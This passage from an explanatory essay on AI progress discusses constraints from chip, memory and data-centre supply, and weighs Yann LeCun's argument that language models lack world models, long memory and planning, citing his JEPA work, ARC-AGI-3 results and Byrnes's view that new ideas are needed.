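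One estimate is that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than training compute has grown. Training compute has grown faster partly because developers have devoted a growing share of the available chips to their largest models, which they cannot do forever. Eventually training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless each run takes longer.

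The supply also depends on memory production. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the fast stacked memory used in AI chips, and new memory factories take years to build. If memory limits the number of copies, as it could in the Lux example, faster processors alone would not allow more copies.

Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. The cost of research could also grow faster than the economy that pays for it. None of these limits stops AI at the human level in particular, because the supply of computing power would still grow, though more slowly. They would mainly slow AI's progress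 beyond that level, unless software can make up the difference.

### Do current designs lack something essential?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that more computing power will not take language models to human-level intelligence. He argues that systems trained mainly to predict the next token of text lack abilities such as understanding the physical world, remembering over long periods, and planning by working out the consequences of actions, and that making these systems larger will not give them these abilities. He does not claim that machines can never reach human-level intelligence, or that they could do so without large computers.

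In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a different design. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. The system would compare several sequences of actions and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. The world model would predict only the important features of a scene, because details such as the movement of every leaf are impossible to predict and rarely matter.

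One of his arguments against language models is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of 1,000 tokens has only a 0.004% chance of being right. The second assumption is wrong in practice for recent models, which write long chains of reasoning, detect mistakes and try again. They can complete tasks that take a person hours.

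LeCun has also argued that text contains too little information. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time. A large model may now train on 200 trillion tokens, or 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes at two bytes per token, which would reduce the difference to a factor of about 2.5. Text could still leave out much of what a child learns by seeing and touching things.

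The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test of his claim about planning. GPT-6 Astra's success at them is strong evidence that systems built on language models can do at least some exploration and planning. It is weaker evidence about the physical world, where rules are less tidy and actions can be irreversible.

The test also shows why LeCun's claim has become hard to judge. Developers now train language models by trial and error on problems, give them images and tools, and add programs that manage their memory. He can say that these additions supply some of what plain language models lacked, which would support his view that design matters but count against his prediction that this line of development will not come close to human ability.

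His argument is stronger on learning. Language models still train on far more words than a person ever hears, and larger computers have not removed that difference. A system that needs so many examples may do poorly where examples are scarce, however many chips it has. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may speed up progress on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without finding a way to learn efficiently in new surroundings. They add that a system working on those tasks might discover such a method itself.

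LeCun's own approach has not yet been shown to do better across a wide range of tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a world model trained on more than a million hours of video, could plan simple movements for a robot arm after further training on 62 hours of robot recordings. That is impressively little robot data, but picking up and moving objects is a much narrower range of work than language models already do.

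Byrnes also expects that a system as capable as von Neumann will require important new ideas, though he thought in 2023 that a much larger language model might pass an easier test of human-level ability. If he and LeCun are right, a lack of ideas, rather than of computing power, currently keeps AI below von Neumann's level. Whoever finds the missing design could then use the data centres that companies are building for language models, provided that it suits the same chips.
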